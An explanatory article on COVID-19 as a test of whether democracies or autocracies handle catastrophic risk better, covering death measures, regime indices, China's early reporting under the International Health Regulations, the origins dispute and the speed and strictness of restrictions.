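# COVID-19 as a test of how democracies and autocracies manage catastrophic risk

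## The question, the regime measures and the death measures

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to nearly every country within a few months of December 2019. Governments of every kind faced the same threat at almost the same time, which is rare in a catastrophe, and political scientists have used the results to compare democracies with autocracies. The comparison also matters for any other danger that develops faster than ordinary lawmaking, including those from artificial intelligence.

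The autocracies did far better on official figures. Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023), in *The politics of COVID-19*, list 41 democracies and 17 autocracies and compare the deaths each government attributed to the disease between January 2020 and June 2022. The democracies average 191 deaths per 100,000 people and the autocracies 52. These are simple averages across countries, so Djibouti counts as much as China. Death rates also vary widely within both groups. Taiwan reported 23 deaths per 100,000 and Hungary 478 among the democracies, while China reported 1 and Russia 259 among the autocracies. The autocratic average also includes Syria and Afghanistan, both under 20, and North Korea at 0.02, a figure Landman and Smallman-Raynor flag as particularly unreliable.

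Official death counts depend on a government's ability to test for the virus and certify deaths, and on its willingness to publish the results. When the two authors instead used estimates of excess mortality, which compare all deaths with the number expected in a normal period, the difference between regimes disappeared. Some other researchers report that it reverses. Much of the dispute over regime type therefore depends on how deaths are counted and which countries are classified as democratic.

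### The pandemic in dates

In late December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. According to Stasavage's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership adopted a principle of "prevention and control" on 7 January 2020, and the government locked down Wuhan and the other large cities of Hubei province on 23 January. By the end of January the WHO had reported 7,818 confirmed cases and declared a public health emergency of international concern.

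Early waves hit Iran, then Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and many governments ordered lockdowns and restricted travel that month. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy, found in *Global democratic trends before and during COVID-19 pandemic* that 59 percent of the world's countries declared a national state of emergency from March onwards.

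Vaccination spread during 2021, disproportionately in richer countries. By August 2022 governments had reported over 571 million cases and nearly 6.4 million deaths. China kept its zero-COVID policy of stamping out all local transmission until December 2022, when it abandoned the policy after protests and a surge of infections. In May 2023 the WHO declared the global emergency over.

### Why either regime might do better

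The argument for autocracy starts with the constraints that slow democracies down. An elected government needs the cooperation of legislatures, courts and provinces, and people used to moving and trading freely resent orders to stay at home. An autocrat can impose a quarantine by decree and suppress protest against it. Landman and Smallman-Raynor explicitly predict that the constraints on democracies should make them respond less well, but add that autocrats have a political motive to under-report cases and deaths.

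The best-known argument on the other side comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who claims in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argues that famine victims are mostly poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for instance through public employment. Prevention is easy for a government that seriously tries, and elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers make it politically dangerous not to try. Sen's main contrast is between India, which had its last famine in 1943 under British rule, and China, where nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61. The policies behind the Chinese famine stayed in place for three years because no opposition party or free newspaper could attack them.

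Sen extends the argument to social and economic disasters in general, but concedes that famine is in many ways the easiest case. Even for famine, the argument has critics. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, examines it against the Bihar famine of 1966–67, in democratic India, and observes that Sen relies partly on assumptions about human motivation rather than on evidence. An epidemic is a harder case because a jobs program helps hungry people whose distress is already visible, whereas epidemic control restricts everybody and works best before most of the harm has appeared. A free press should help a society notice the threat, but it is much less clear whether it helps a government persuade voters to accept restrictions early.

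The first months of COVID-19 partly supported Sen's thesis. Officials in Wuhan silenced doctors and played down the outbreak, as his argument would predict, but China then contained the disease. A January 2021 commentary in The Japan Times called the thesis half confirmed. In *Listening as governance*, Sen argued that governments fighting a pandemic need informed public discussion and should not muzzle the media. His example of a government that failed to listen was India, a democracy, which imposed its 2020 lockdown with four hours' notice and left migrant workers to find their way home. Daily Maverick (2021), a South African news site, reported his criticism of that decision.

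The political scientist David Stasavage treats the two expectations as halves of one trade-off. He argues that centralized power lets an autocracy act quickly but also hide a problem, while in a democracy bad news gets out but dispersed power slows the response. He traces the pattern back a thousand years through famines, which pre-modern rulers understood better than disease. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze Valley in 1012, the Song emperor Zhenzong sent thirty thousand bushels of drought-resistant seed to the stricken areas, with officials to train the farmers. In 862, under an earlier dynasty, the emperor Yizong had kept requisitioning food from two starving provinces to supply his armies. England's Edward II could not have ignored the Great Famine that began in 1315, because he ruled alongside a parliament. But he had only a few dozen officials under his direct command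 and could not enforce his price controls or export limits.

The comparison between Song China and medieval England is good evidence that a bureaucracy lets rulers do things they otherwise could not. It is weaker evidence about regime type, because the two differed in both respects. Stasavage partly allows for this by limiting his claim about swift action to autocracies with high state capacity, meaning the ability to carry out decisions across a territory. An autocracy without that capacity should have the weaknesses of both regime types, and he cites Burundi, which expelled WHO officials while trying to ignore the virus.

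Stasavage's advice to democracies also exposes a gap in Sen's mechanism. He distrusts emergency powers, which leaders abuse, and thinks local governments cannot cope alone, so he wants democracies to build capacity for prevention in advance. Yet the American evidence he reviews suggests that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preventing disasters. In 1976 President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a new influenza strain, and was ridiculed when the strain turned out to be mild. Electoral pressure may therefore do little to make governments prepare for a future epidemic, even if it works well against a visible famine.

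Another argument for democracy is that people comply more readily with a government they chose. Kleinfeld (2020), in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?*, agreed in March 2020 that social control depends more on voluntary compliance than on enforcement. But the surveys she cited ranked China's government first in the world for public trust and Italy's near the bottom. If those surveys are even roughly right, electing a government does not automatically make people more willing to comply with it.

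### Scoring regime type

Researchers mostly take their regime scores from Polity, Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Polity rates countries from −10 to +10 according to how they choose and constrain their rulers, but its standard series stops in 2018. Freedom House, an American non-profit, awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, has drawn on more than 5,000 country experts and covers 182 countries. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns their ratings into indices. The Electoral Democracy Index combines five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the score is a weighted average, in which strength on one component can offset weakness on another.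 The other half comes from multiplying all five together, so a single failure, such as rigged elections, pulls down the whole score.

The Liberal Democracy Index, which many pandemic studies use, adds a liberal component. That component averages three things: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints on the executive, according to WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*, an entry in a University of Bremen database. Let P be the electoral score, L the liberal component, and p the value of P raised to the power 1.585. Then:

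Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25p + 0.25L + 0.5pL

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with P = 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would score exactly 0.5. In that case p is about 0.33, and the three terms are 0.08, 0.25 and 0.17. A country with no electoral democracy can score at most 0.25, however good its courts are.

The Economist Intelligence Unit is the research arm of the group that owns *The Economist*. Its *Democracy Index 2020* scores countries from 0 to 10 in each of five categories: electoral process and pluralism, functioning of government, political participation, political culture, and civil liberties. It then sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. A hybrid regime, broadly, holds contested elections but limits opposition, media or courts.

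This index is a poor choice for a study of pandemic deaths because a fifth of its overall score, the plain average of five categories, measures how well government functions. In the Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), Singapore scores 5.33 on elections and 7.14 on functioning of government. Its overall score is 6.18, just above the threshold of 6 for a flawed democracy. Without the government category, its average would be about 5.9, and it would be a hybrid regime. Landman and Smallman-Raynor classify it as an autocracy. If capable governments save lives, counting capability as part of democracy will make democracy appear to save lives, whatever effect elections have.

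A second fault is specific to the pandemic years. In 2020, the Economist Intelligence Unit marked many countries down for restricting civil liberties and weakening accountability during the emergency. France fell from full to flawed democracy because of its lockdowns and other limits on movement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Covid responses chip away at democratic norms worldwide* (2021). A country with a severe outbreak might therefore lock down and lose democracy points, and a researcher who correlated those points with deaths would have the causation backwards.

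Scores from 2019 avoid most of this problem. Landman and Smallman-Raynor use V-Dem scores for 2021 and acknowledge that they assume a constant level of democracy throughout. V-Dem separates elections and checks on power from administrative competence better than the Economist index does, so its pre-pandemic scores are the most sensible starting point.

### Excess mortality and age

Excess mortality sidesteps the question of what each death certificate gives as the cause. The formula is a subtraction:

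excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected without the pandemic

Researchers estimate the expected number of deaths, or baseline, from past trends. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the baseline might be about 100,000 deaths a year. If 112,000 people die in a pandemic year, there are about 12,000 excess deaths, or 120 per 100,000 people. The mortality gap is excess deaths minus official COVID-19 deaths, so if the government attributed 4,000 deaths to COVID-19, the gap is about 8,000.

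A gap that large may mean undercounting, though some of it could come from people who died because hospitals were full or because they put off treatment. The measure also subtracts deaths that lockdowns prevented, such as those from influenza or traffic accidents, so it can fall below zero. Among the 155 countries for which Landman and Smallman-Raynor had complete data, estimates for 2020 and 2021 run from −47 per 100,000 in Iceland to 735 in Bolivia. The average is 158, compared with 100 for reported deaths, and the correlation between the two measures is only 0.56.

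The weak point of excess death estimates is the baseline, the number of deaths expected without the pandemic. If expected deaths in the invented country were 2 percent higher, at 102,000, the excess would shrink by a sixth. Many poorer countries lack complete death registers, so researchers there have to model the observed deaths too.

Age raises a separate problem, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to the old. People aged 65 and over made up 28.4 percent of Japan's population in 2020 and 1.3 percent of the population of the United Arab Emirates. Suppose the virus kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 20 of every 100,000 younger people in each of two countries. If a fifth of the first country's population and a twentieth of the second's are over 65, their overall death rates are 216 and 69 per 100,000. The first country's rate is about three times as high, although people of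 the same age face the same risk in both. Since wealthy democracies tend to have old populations, comparing raw death rates puts them at a disadvantage.

Subtracting a baseline does not remove this bias, because it removes only the deaths expected in normal times, and an older population still has more people vulnerable to the virus. A better method is to apply each country's death rates by age group to one standard population, but this requires reliable data on deaths by age. Landman and Smallman-Raynor instead control for the share of people over 65. This is cruder, since it treats a 66-year-old and a 90-year-old alike, but the data exist for almost every country.

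### The stringency index

Most studies compare government responses using the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. Its stringency index scores each country daily from 0 to 100 on the strictness of its lockdown-style rules, such as school and workplace closures, stay-at-home orders and travel bans. In Landman and Smallman-Raynor's data, the average over 2020 and 2021 is 52, with a high of 74 in Honduras and a low of about 10 in Nicaragua. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes Nicaragua as authoritarian, so its government presumably had the power to coerce and chose not to use it.

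A high score on the index does not mean a country's response succeeded. Stricter countries reported more deaths, probably in part because governments tightened the rules when people were already dying. The index also covers only the rules, so a country where police did not enforce a curfew scores the same as one where people obeyed it.

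## How the first outbreak was reported in China and to the WHO

After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which Chinese officials concealed for months, China built an electronic system through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national health authorities. The government also asked doctors to report any pneumonia of unknown cause, hoping to catch another SARS early. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan noticed and reported the new disease, but the head of China's national disease control agency first heard of the outbreak through social media.

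### From the hospitals to Beijing

Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang, shows that hospitals had reported cases to local disease control centers by 27 December. The same day, a commercial laboratory in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus in a sample from a Wuhan patient. On 30 December, Wuhan's municipal health commission ordered hospitals to report any similar cases and keep the matter secret. News of the outbreak leaked anyway, and George Gao, director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), saw it online that evening and sent teams to Wuhan. On the afternoon of 31 December, the commission announced 27 cases, with national approval, but did not mention the coronavirus.

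The authorities announced the outbreak four days after the first hospital reports, which was quick compared with SARS, but for nearly three weeks afterwards they played down what they knew. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for linking the outbreak to SARS or a similar virus, and national television broadcast the news the next day. On 3 January the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group, for spreading "false rumours", according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Li died of COVID-19 the following month. The rumors were close to the truth, since Chinese researchers later found that the new virus shared 79.5 percent of its genetic sequence with the SARS virus.

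Local officials had reasons to avoid reporting bad news. They owe their posts to superiors rather than voters, and the legislatures of Wuhan and Hubei were holding their annual meetings in the first half of January. After announcing 41 confirmed cases on 11 January, the Wuhan health commission disclosed no more until 18 January. Local incentives explain only part of the concealment, because on 1 January an official of the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any data or results on the outbreak.

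The way officials searched for cases also hid the spread between people. The case definition of 30 December covered pneumonia patients who had been to the Huanan Seafood Market, and their relatives. From 4 January, patients with the same symptoms could transfer to the hospital treating the outbreak only if they had a link to the market. Counting mainly people who visited one market will make it look like the source of nearly every infection. Yet on 3 January doctors at Wuhan's Zhongnan Hospital identified an infected family of three, none of whom had been to the market. On 9 January the hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system, which confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared from the system.

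The virus's genetic sequence, which other countries needed to design tests, also came out late. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main official inquiry into the early response, was commissioned by the WHO at its members' request. It found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January. A Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen had a complete sequence on 5 January, warned the National Health Commission and submitted the sequence to an open database, but it became public only on 11 January. China gave the WHO its official version on 12 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China the next day, and the WHO said the shared sequence helped countries diagnose cases quickly. Access nine days earlier could therefore have been useful, even if most countries would have had no cases to test.

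The gap between what Chinese health officials said privately and publicly was clearest in mid-January. On 14 January the National Health Commission held a confidential teleconference on the outbreak, and on 15 January it sent provincial health authorities 63 pages of instructions to act on within five hours. China CDC moved to its highest emergency level without announcing it. Also on 15 January, the Wuhan commission published a statement calling the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission low, and the National Health Commission told the WHO the same.

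*Fighting Covid-19* (2020), a Chinese government white paper from the State Council Information Office, describes the teleconference differently. It says the health commission warned the provinces of "great uncertainty" and could not rule out further spread. It also says a team of senior experts did not establish that people were infecting each other until the night of 19 January. Officials may have been unsure, but they warned the provinces while reassuring the public and the WHO. On the evening of 20 January one of the experts, Zhong Nanshan, confirmed on national television that the virus spread between people and had infected 14 medical staff.

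### What the rules required of China

The WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), or IHR, bind nearly every country. Member states rewrote them after SARS, partly to stop governments from hiding outbreaks. Four articles governed the exchange of information in 2020.

| Article | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A state assesses events on its territory and notifies the WHO of any that may be an international emergency. It then keeps supplying details such as laboratory results and case numbers. | 24 hours from assessment |
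| 7 | A state with evidence of an unusual event that may be an international emergency gives the WHO all relevant public health information. | None stated |
| 9 | The WHO may use reports from unofficial sources, but must seek verification from the state concerned before acting on them. States report risks abroad that they detect through imported or exported cases. | 24 hours for states' reports, as far as practicable |
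| 10 | A state replies to a WHO request to verify a report, and supplies the information it has. | 24 hours |

Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, states must notify the WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, including SARS, qualify automatically. States have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it qualifies.

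A cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases was certainly unusual and probably serious, so the outbreak arguably met the test for notifying the WHO by 30 December, when the National Health Commission learned of it. Even if China took the full 48 hours to assess it, Article 6 required a notification by about 2 January. According to the Independent Panel, the WHO instead found out in three ways on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency asked it about media reports, a disease-monitoring website posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and the WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan commission's public bulletin. In its first timeline, which it replaced two months later, the WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster, which readers could take to mean a formal notification.

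China has a better case under Article 10. The WHO's regional office asked for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases that day. This met the 24-hour limit if the limit is counted from the formal request.

China's conduct is hardest to defend under Article 7, which requires a state to share all relevant information. That included the Wuhan institute's sequence and the patients with no link to the market. Article 9 mostly concerns parties other than China. It allowed the WHO to follow up the Taiwanese inquiry and the translated news story, and it applied to Thailand, which notified the WHO of its imported case on the day it confirmed the infection.

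China denies that it breached its obligations. *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), a second white paper from the State Council Information Office, claims wide international agreement that China "fully, timely and effectively fulfilled" them. It cites the public bulletin of 31 December, regular updates to the WHO from 3 January and the genome submission of 12 January. Critics accept most of these dates but object to what the official account leaves out. The 2020 white paper's entry for 1 January records a new leadership group for the outbreak, but not the punishment of the eight people or the order to the Wuhan institute.

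The Independent Panel did not rule on whether China broke the regulations and wrote that its aim was not to assign blame. It praised the Wuhan doctors and mainly criticized the alert system, whose verification and confidentiality rules made it too slow for a respiratory virus. It also thought the WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission until the evidence showed otherwise. The panel had been blunter in its January 2021 interim report, which concluded that Chinese authorities could have applied health measures more forcefully in January 2020. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reported China's complaint that the panel was unfairly judging its response at a time when officials were still trying to understand the virus.

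The WHO was also slow to declare an emergency. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split on whether to recommend a declaration. The director-general declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, after a visit to China and a second committee meeting. By then there were 98 cases in 18 other countries. The panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

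### The lockdown, and what an earlier one could have prevented

Once the leadership acknowledged the danger, it moved very fast. Xi Jinping approved closing off Wuhan and the rest of Hubei on 22 January. At about 2:30 the next morning, the city announced that it would seal its exits at 10 a.m., and about 500,000 people left in the hours between. By then China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths, though later evidence suggests that deaths in Wuhan were undercounted. The government later sent more than 40,000 health workers to Hubei. Concealment followed by rapid mobilization fits Stasavage's account of autocracies with high state capacity.

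*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much harm the lost time did. One co-author worked at Wuhan's disease control center. The model divides the population of each of 340 Chinese cities into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed, meaning recovered or isolated. It starts with five infected people in Wuhan on 1 December 2019 and assumes that each infects 2.2 others on average if nobody intervenes. It uses smartphone location data to estimate how many infectious people travel between cities each day.

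The researchers then added three kinds of measures to the model: limits on travel between cities, faster detection and isolation of cases, and reduced contact within cities. They ran it 1,000 times for each starting date. If all the measures had begun one week earlier, China would have had 66 percent fewer cases (the middle half of the simulations ranged from 50 to 82 percent), and the number of affected cities would have fallen from 308 to 192. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 86 percent of cases and reduced the number of affected cities to 130. Starting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95 percent of cases and reduced the number of cities to 61. Starting one week later would have tripled the number of cases.

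These results are close to what simple exponential growth predicts. If cases triple every week, the outbreak is a third of the size one week earlier, a ninth two weeks earlier and a twenty-seventh three weeks earlier, so starting measures at those points would reduce cases by 67, 89 and 96 percent. The main finding therefore depends more on how fast the early epidemic grew than on the details of the phone data.

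The longer head starts are much less realistic than one week. Three weeks before the lockdown, on 2 January, Wuhan had announced 27 cases and Chinese scientists had not yet developed a test for the virus. It is hard to imagine any government closing a city of 11 million people on that evidence. By 16 January, one week before the lockdown, Beijing had sent its confidential instructions to the provinces, so the 66 percent estimate better indicates what candor might have achieved.

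Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their infection data came from early patients with symptoms, that the weather may have contributed to the decline, and that phone records miss many children. Their estimates cover only mainland China and do not show that an earlier lockdown would have prevented the pandemic. Even in the three-week scenario, the virus reached 61 cities.

Detecting and isolating cases did more to limit the outbreak than reducing contact. Without faster detection there would have been about five times as many cases, compared with 2.6 times as many without the contact limits. Wuhan closed too late to keep the virus from spreading beyond the city, because most of the holiday travelers had already left. Good reporting would have helped most with finding and isolating the sick, which Wuhan's restrictive case definition had made harder.

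### How other governments used the warning

By the end of January 2020, no government could blame its inaction on Chinese secrecy. China had locked down Wuhan, a city the size of London, the virus's genome was public, and human-to-human spread was confirmed. On 30 January the WHO declared an international emergency, its highest alert, and its emergency committee advised that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most countries did little until March, and the Independent Panel called February "a lost month".

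The panel says governments delayed because they did not appreciate the threat and because waiting to see how serious it was seemed less disruptive than acting. The United States declared a public health emergency on 31 January and barred most foreign travelers who had recently been in China, but it took few measures at home for weeks. Many countries, including some with a free press, at first tested only people who had both symptoms and a recent trip to Wuhan, so they could not find local transmission. Wuhan had made much the same mistake when it insisted that cases have a link to the market.

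Governments had 41 days between the declaration of 30 January and the WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March. The delay in China, from the first bulletin to the confirmation of 20 January, lasted about half as long. It did more damage per day, since the outbreak was still in one city and only the Chinese authorities could contain it there. But the wasted February counts against the idea that open societies respond well because bad news gets out. Voters and journalists in Europe and America had the news, and few demanded restrictions. The panel's examples of aggressive containment include South Korea and New Zealand as well as China and Vietnam, so both democracies and autocracies were among the early responders.

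### The search for the origin

The dispute over the virus's origin has tested China's cooperation for much longer than the first weeks of the outbreak did. In January and February 2021, a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts spent 28 days in Wuhan. Its terms of reference were to map the earliest cases, examine the role of the market and explore how the virus might have reached humans (WHO 2021, annexes). The team judged spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from the original animal host "possible-to-likely", arrival on frozen food "possible", and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".

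China treats that study as nearly final. Its 2025 white paper maintains that no later finding has contradicted the study's conclusions and that research within China into the virus's origin has ended. It adds that all 457 animal samples from the Huanan market tested negative, and suggests that imported frozen food may have brought the virus to Wuhan.

The WHO disagreed and set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In 2023 SAGO reviewed genetic data from the market that China CDC had just released, about three years after collecting the samples. The data showed that animals susceptible to the virus had been at the market, possibly including a source of human infections, but did not establish which animal, if any, had carried it. SAGO published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) in June of that year. The WHO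 (2025) stressed in its announcement that SAGO had not received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis.

CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported in *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* that, according to WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, China had withheld three kinds of information despite repeated requests. These were hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. Tedros said that both an animal origin and a laboratory leak remained possible. Twenty-three of the 27 original members of SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on pathogen origins, later wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that the question stays open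 while such requests go unanswered.

China's withholding of data does not favor one explanation of the origin, because a government might hide evidence of an unsafe market as readily as evidence of an unsafe laboratory. Other countries have also withheld information. Tedros added that the WHO had asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin but had seen neither the reports nor the underlying data. Intelligence services in the United States and Germany, among others, have assessed the origin.

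### New rules since the pandemic

WHO members amended the IHR in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to the WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). They create a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name a national authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. This should help with the confusion of February 2020, when governments did not treat the WHO's existing alert as urgent. The amendments do less about concealment, because the WHO still cannot enter a country without its consent or penalize one that withholds information.

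Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organization, explains in its guide *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) that the provisions bind every WHO member that does not opt out. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. He had started the same process in July 2020, but President Biden reversed it. China remained a member, whatever its failures of disclosure. The departure of the United States, a democracy and the WHO's largest funder, weakened the organization, which has to ask other governments for their data.

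The other main reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the WHO's assembly adopted in May 2025. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit*. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026 for agreeing on it.

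The two halves of that bargain are the main obstacle. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries, reports that the September round also left open which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

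After another round of talks in November 2026, governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex by the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026). Until the treaty takes effect, a country that sequences a new virus mainly has the same general duty to share relevant information that China had in January 2020.

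## How fast governments imposed restrictions and how far people complied

By February 2020 governments everywhere had been warned. Comparisons of how regimes responded often merge three measures: how many days governments waited before restricting contact, how strict their rules were once they acted, and how much less people moved about. These measures can diverge widely. Singapore was isolating suspected cases from Wuhan from 2 January but did not close its schools until 7 April, 75 days after its first confirmed infection. El Salvador announced the closure of its schools on 11 March, before it had confirmed any infections. A ranking by speed of school closure therefore puts El Salvador far ahead of Singapore, although Singapore's government was arguably better prepared.

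### Days until the first restriction

Early research found that democracies imposed restrictions later than autocracies. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) examined how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools or workplaces, banned public meetings or ordered people to stay at home. The most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow, and Cheibub and colleagues concluded that entrenched rights are hard to override. But once the threat of death was severe enough, many democracies took the same steps as autocracies. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, for reasons the study could not explain.

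Governments may have timed their restrictions partly by watching their neighbors. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Almost 80 percent of these countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their epidemics were at very different stages. The paper's event-history model estimates the daily rate at which governments that have not yet adopted a measure do so, starting from the country's first confirmed case and counting only nationwide measures. A hazard ratio above 1 means faster adoption, and one below 1 means slower.

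Each additional country in the same region that had already adopted a measure raised the daily rate of adoption by 32 percent (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Each additional point on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, here scaled from 0 to 100, lowered the rate by 6 percent (hazard ratio 0.94, interval 0.88 to just under 1). A difference of nine points, the standard deviation among these countries, lowers the rate by about 43 percent. Two more neighbors with the measure in place would roughly offset that. The more democratic countries also reacted more strongly to their neighbors, while a country's own death rate predicted its timing poorly.

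Sebhatu and colleagues read the neighbor effect as imitation under uncertainty, since a government that acts along with others is harder to blame. But governments may also have been responding to their own risk, because the virus crosses borders and a country whose neighbors are locking down probably has infections that its tests have missed. Controlling for reported deaths only partly accounts for this, because deaths in early March reflected infections from weeks before. The democracy result is also statistically fragile (p = 0.048). Because the group studied includes hardly any autocracies, the result is evidence that strong democracies were slower than weaker ones, mainly in closing schools and workplaces.

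The difference mostly disappears in a much wider comparison. Event-history models estimate how quickly 186 countries adopted eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic aid between 30 January 2020, when the WHO declared an emergency, and mid-2021. The models compare liberal democracies, electoral democracies (free elections but weaker legal protections), electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, and treat mild and severe versions of each measure separately. Most of the hazard ratios are close to 1 and not statistically significant, and the overall result holds across 3,696 versions of the models. Among the few exceptions, closed autocracies moved faster to strict workplace closures, while liberal democracies appear to have been quicker to require public events to be cancelled. Autocracies were no slower to lift restrictions.

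The results conflict most directly on school closures. Stronger democracies closed schools later in the OECD, but across 170 countries, more democratic governments closed them sooner when region, reported cases and government effectiveness are held constant. Each point on a ten-point version of the same democracy index raised the daily rate of closure by about 35 percent, and moving from Turkey's level of democracy to Chile's shortened the expected wait by 8 to 11 days. In the 186-country models, regime type made no consistent difference.

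Administrative quality probably explains some of this delay. Among the 170 countries, more effective governments waited longer. Going from Egypt's level of effectiveness to Italy's added about 8 days. Effective governments introduced testing and tracing sooner, hoping to avoid more disruptive measures. Singapore's education minister explained the decision to keep schools open by saying "We still have options", unlike countries forced into sudden closures. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for income, tax revenue and hospital beds, but not for the quality of the civil service. The strongest democracies in the OECD also tend to have capable administrations, so some of the delay that looks like an effect of democracy may have happened because capable officials were confident.

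That does not explain why the two larger comparisons disagree, since both control for government effectiveness. Their disagreement probably comes from modeling choices. The 170-country estimates compare only countries that confirmed their first case on the same day. The fuller versions of the 186-country models control for how strict the rules were the day before, which could hide part of a real difference between regimes. Neither comparison finds that autocracies generally acted sooner.

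The school data also bear on Stasavage's argument that dispersed power slows a democracy down. Checks on the executive, a presidential system and strong regional governments made no measurable difference to how soon schools closed. Countries with more electoral competition closed schools sooner, presumably because politicians who can lose office fear being blamed for deaths. Voter turnout did not have the same effect. Some autocracies, such as Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, also closed their schools fairly quickly.

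Democracies showed little clear advantage in the speed of economic aid, even though their leaders need the votes of people losing their jobs. Authoritarian governments appear slower to announce stimulus packages in the raw data, but the difference disappears after adjusting for wealth, government effectiveness and other national characteristics. Income support shows no clear difference between regimes. Only narrow debt relief, covering a single kind of contract, came faster in liberal democracies.

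### How strict the rules were

*Covid-19 and the future of democracy* (Frey, Presidente and Chen, 2025) found that autocracies tended to impose stricter measures. Over a longer period, ending on 10 December 2020 just before vaccination began in most countries, the stringency index averaged 61 in countries with below-average Freedom House scores and 59 in the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both findings can be true if democracies were more cautious about imposing restrictions at first and then caught up, as Cheibub and colleagues observed.

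History may explain some of the variation among democracies. Trein (2025), in *Path Dependence in Crisis*, analyzed three years of data from 31 mostly democratic countries. After adjusting for current levels of democracy, wealth and government effectiveness, he found that countries with a history of authoritarian rule adopted stricter rules, and those with historically strong civil societies adopted laxer ones. Trein argues that past coercion made restrictions seem normal to both officials and citizens. The sample is small for a claim about inherited norms, though, and countries with an authoritarian past have much else in common, including geography. If he is right, two equally democratic governments could adopt very different rules for reasons that a 2019 regime score does not capture.

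### How much people moved

The case for democracy is stronger on compliance. Autocracies had stricter rules, but Frey and colleagues found that these rules reduced movement less than those in democracies did. Countries with a collectivist culture, which puts the group before the individual, also reduced movement more than individualist ones.

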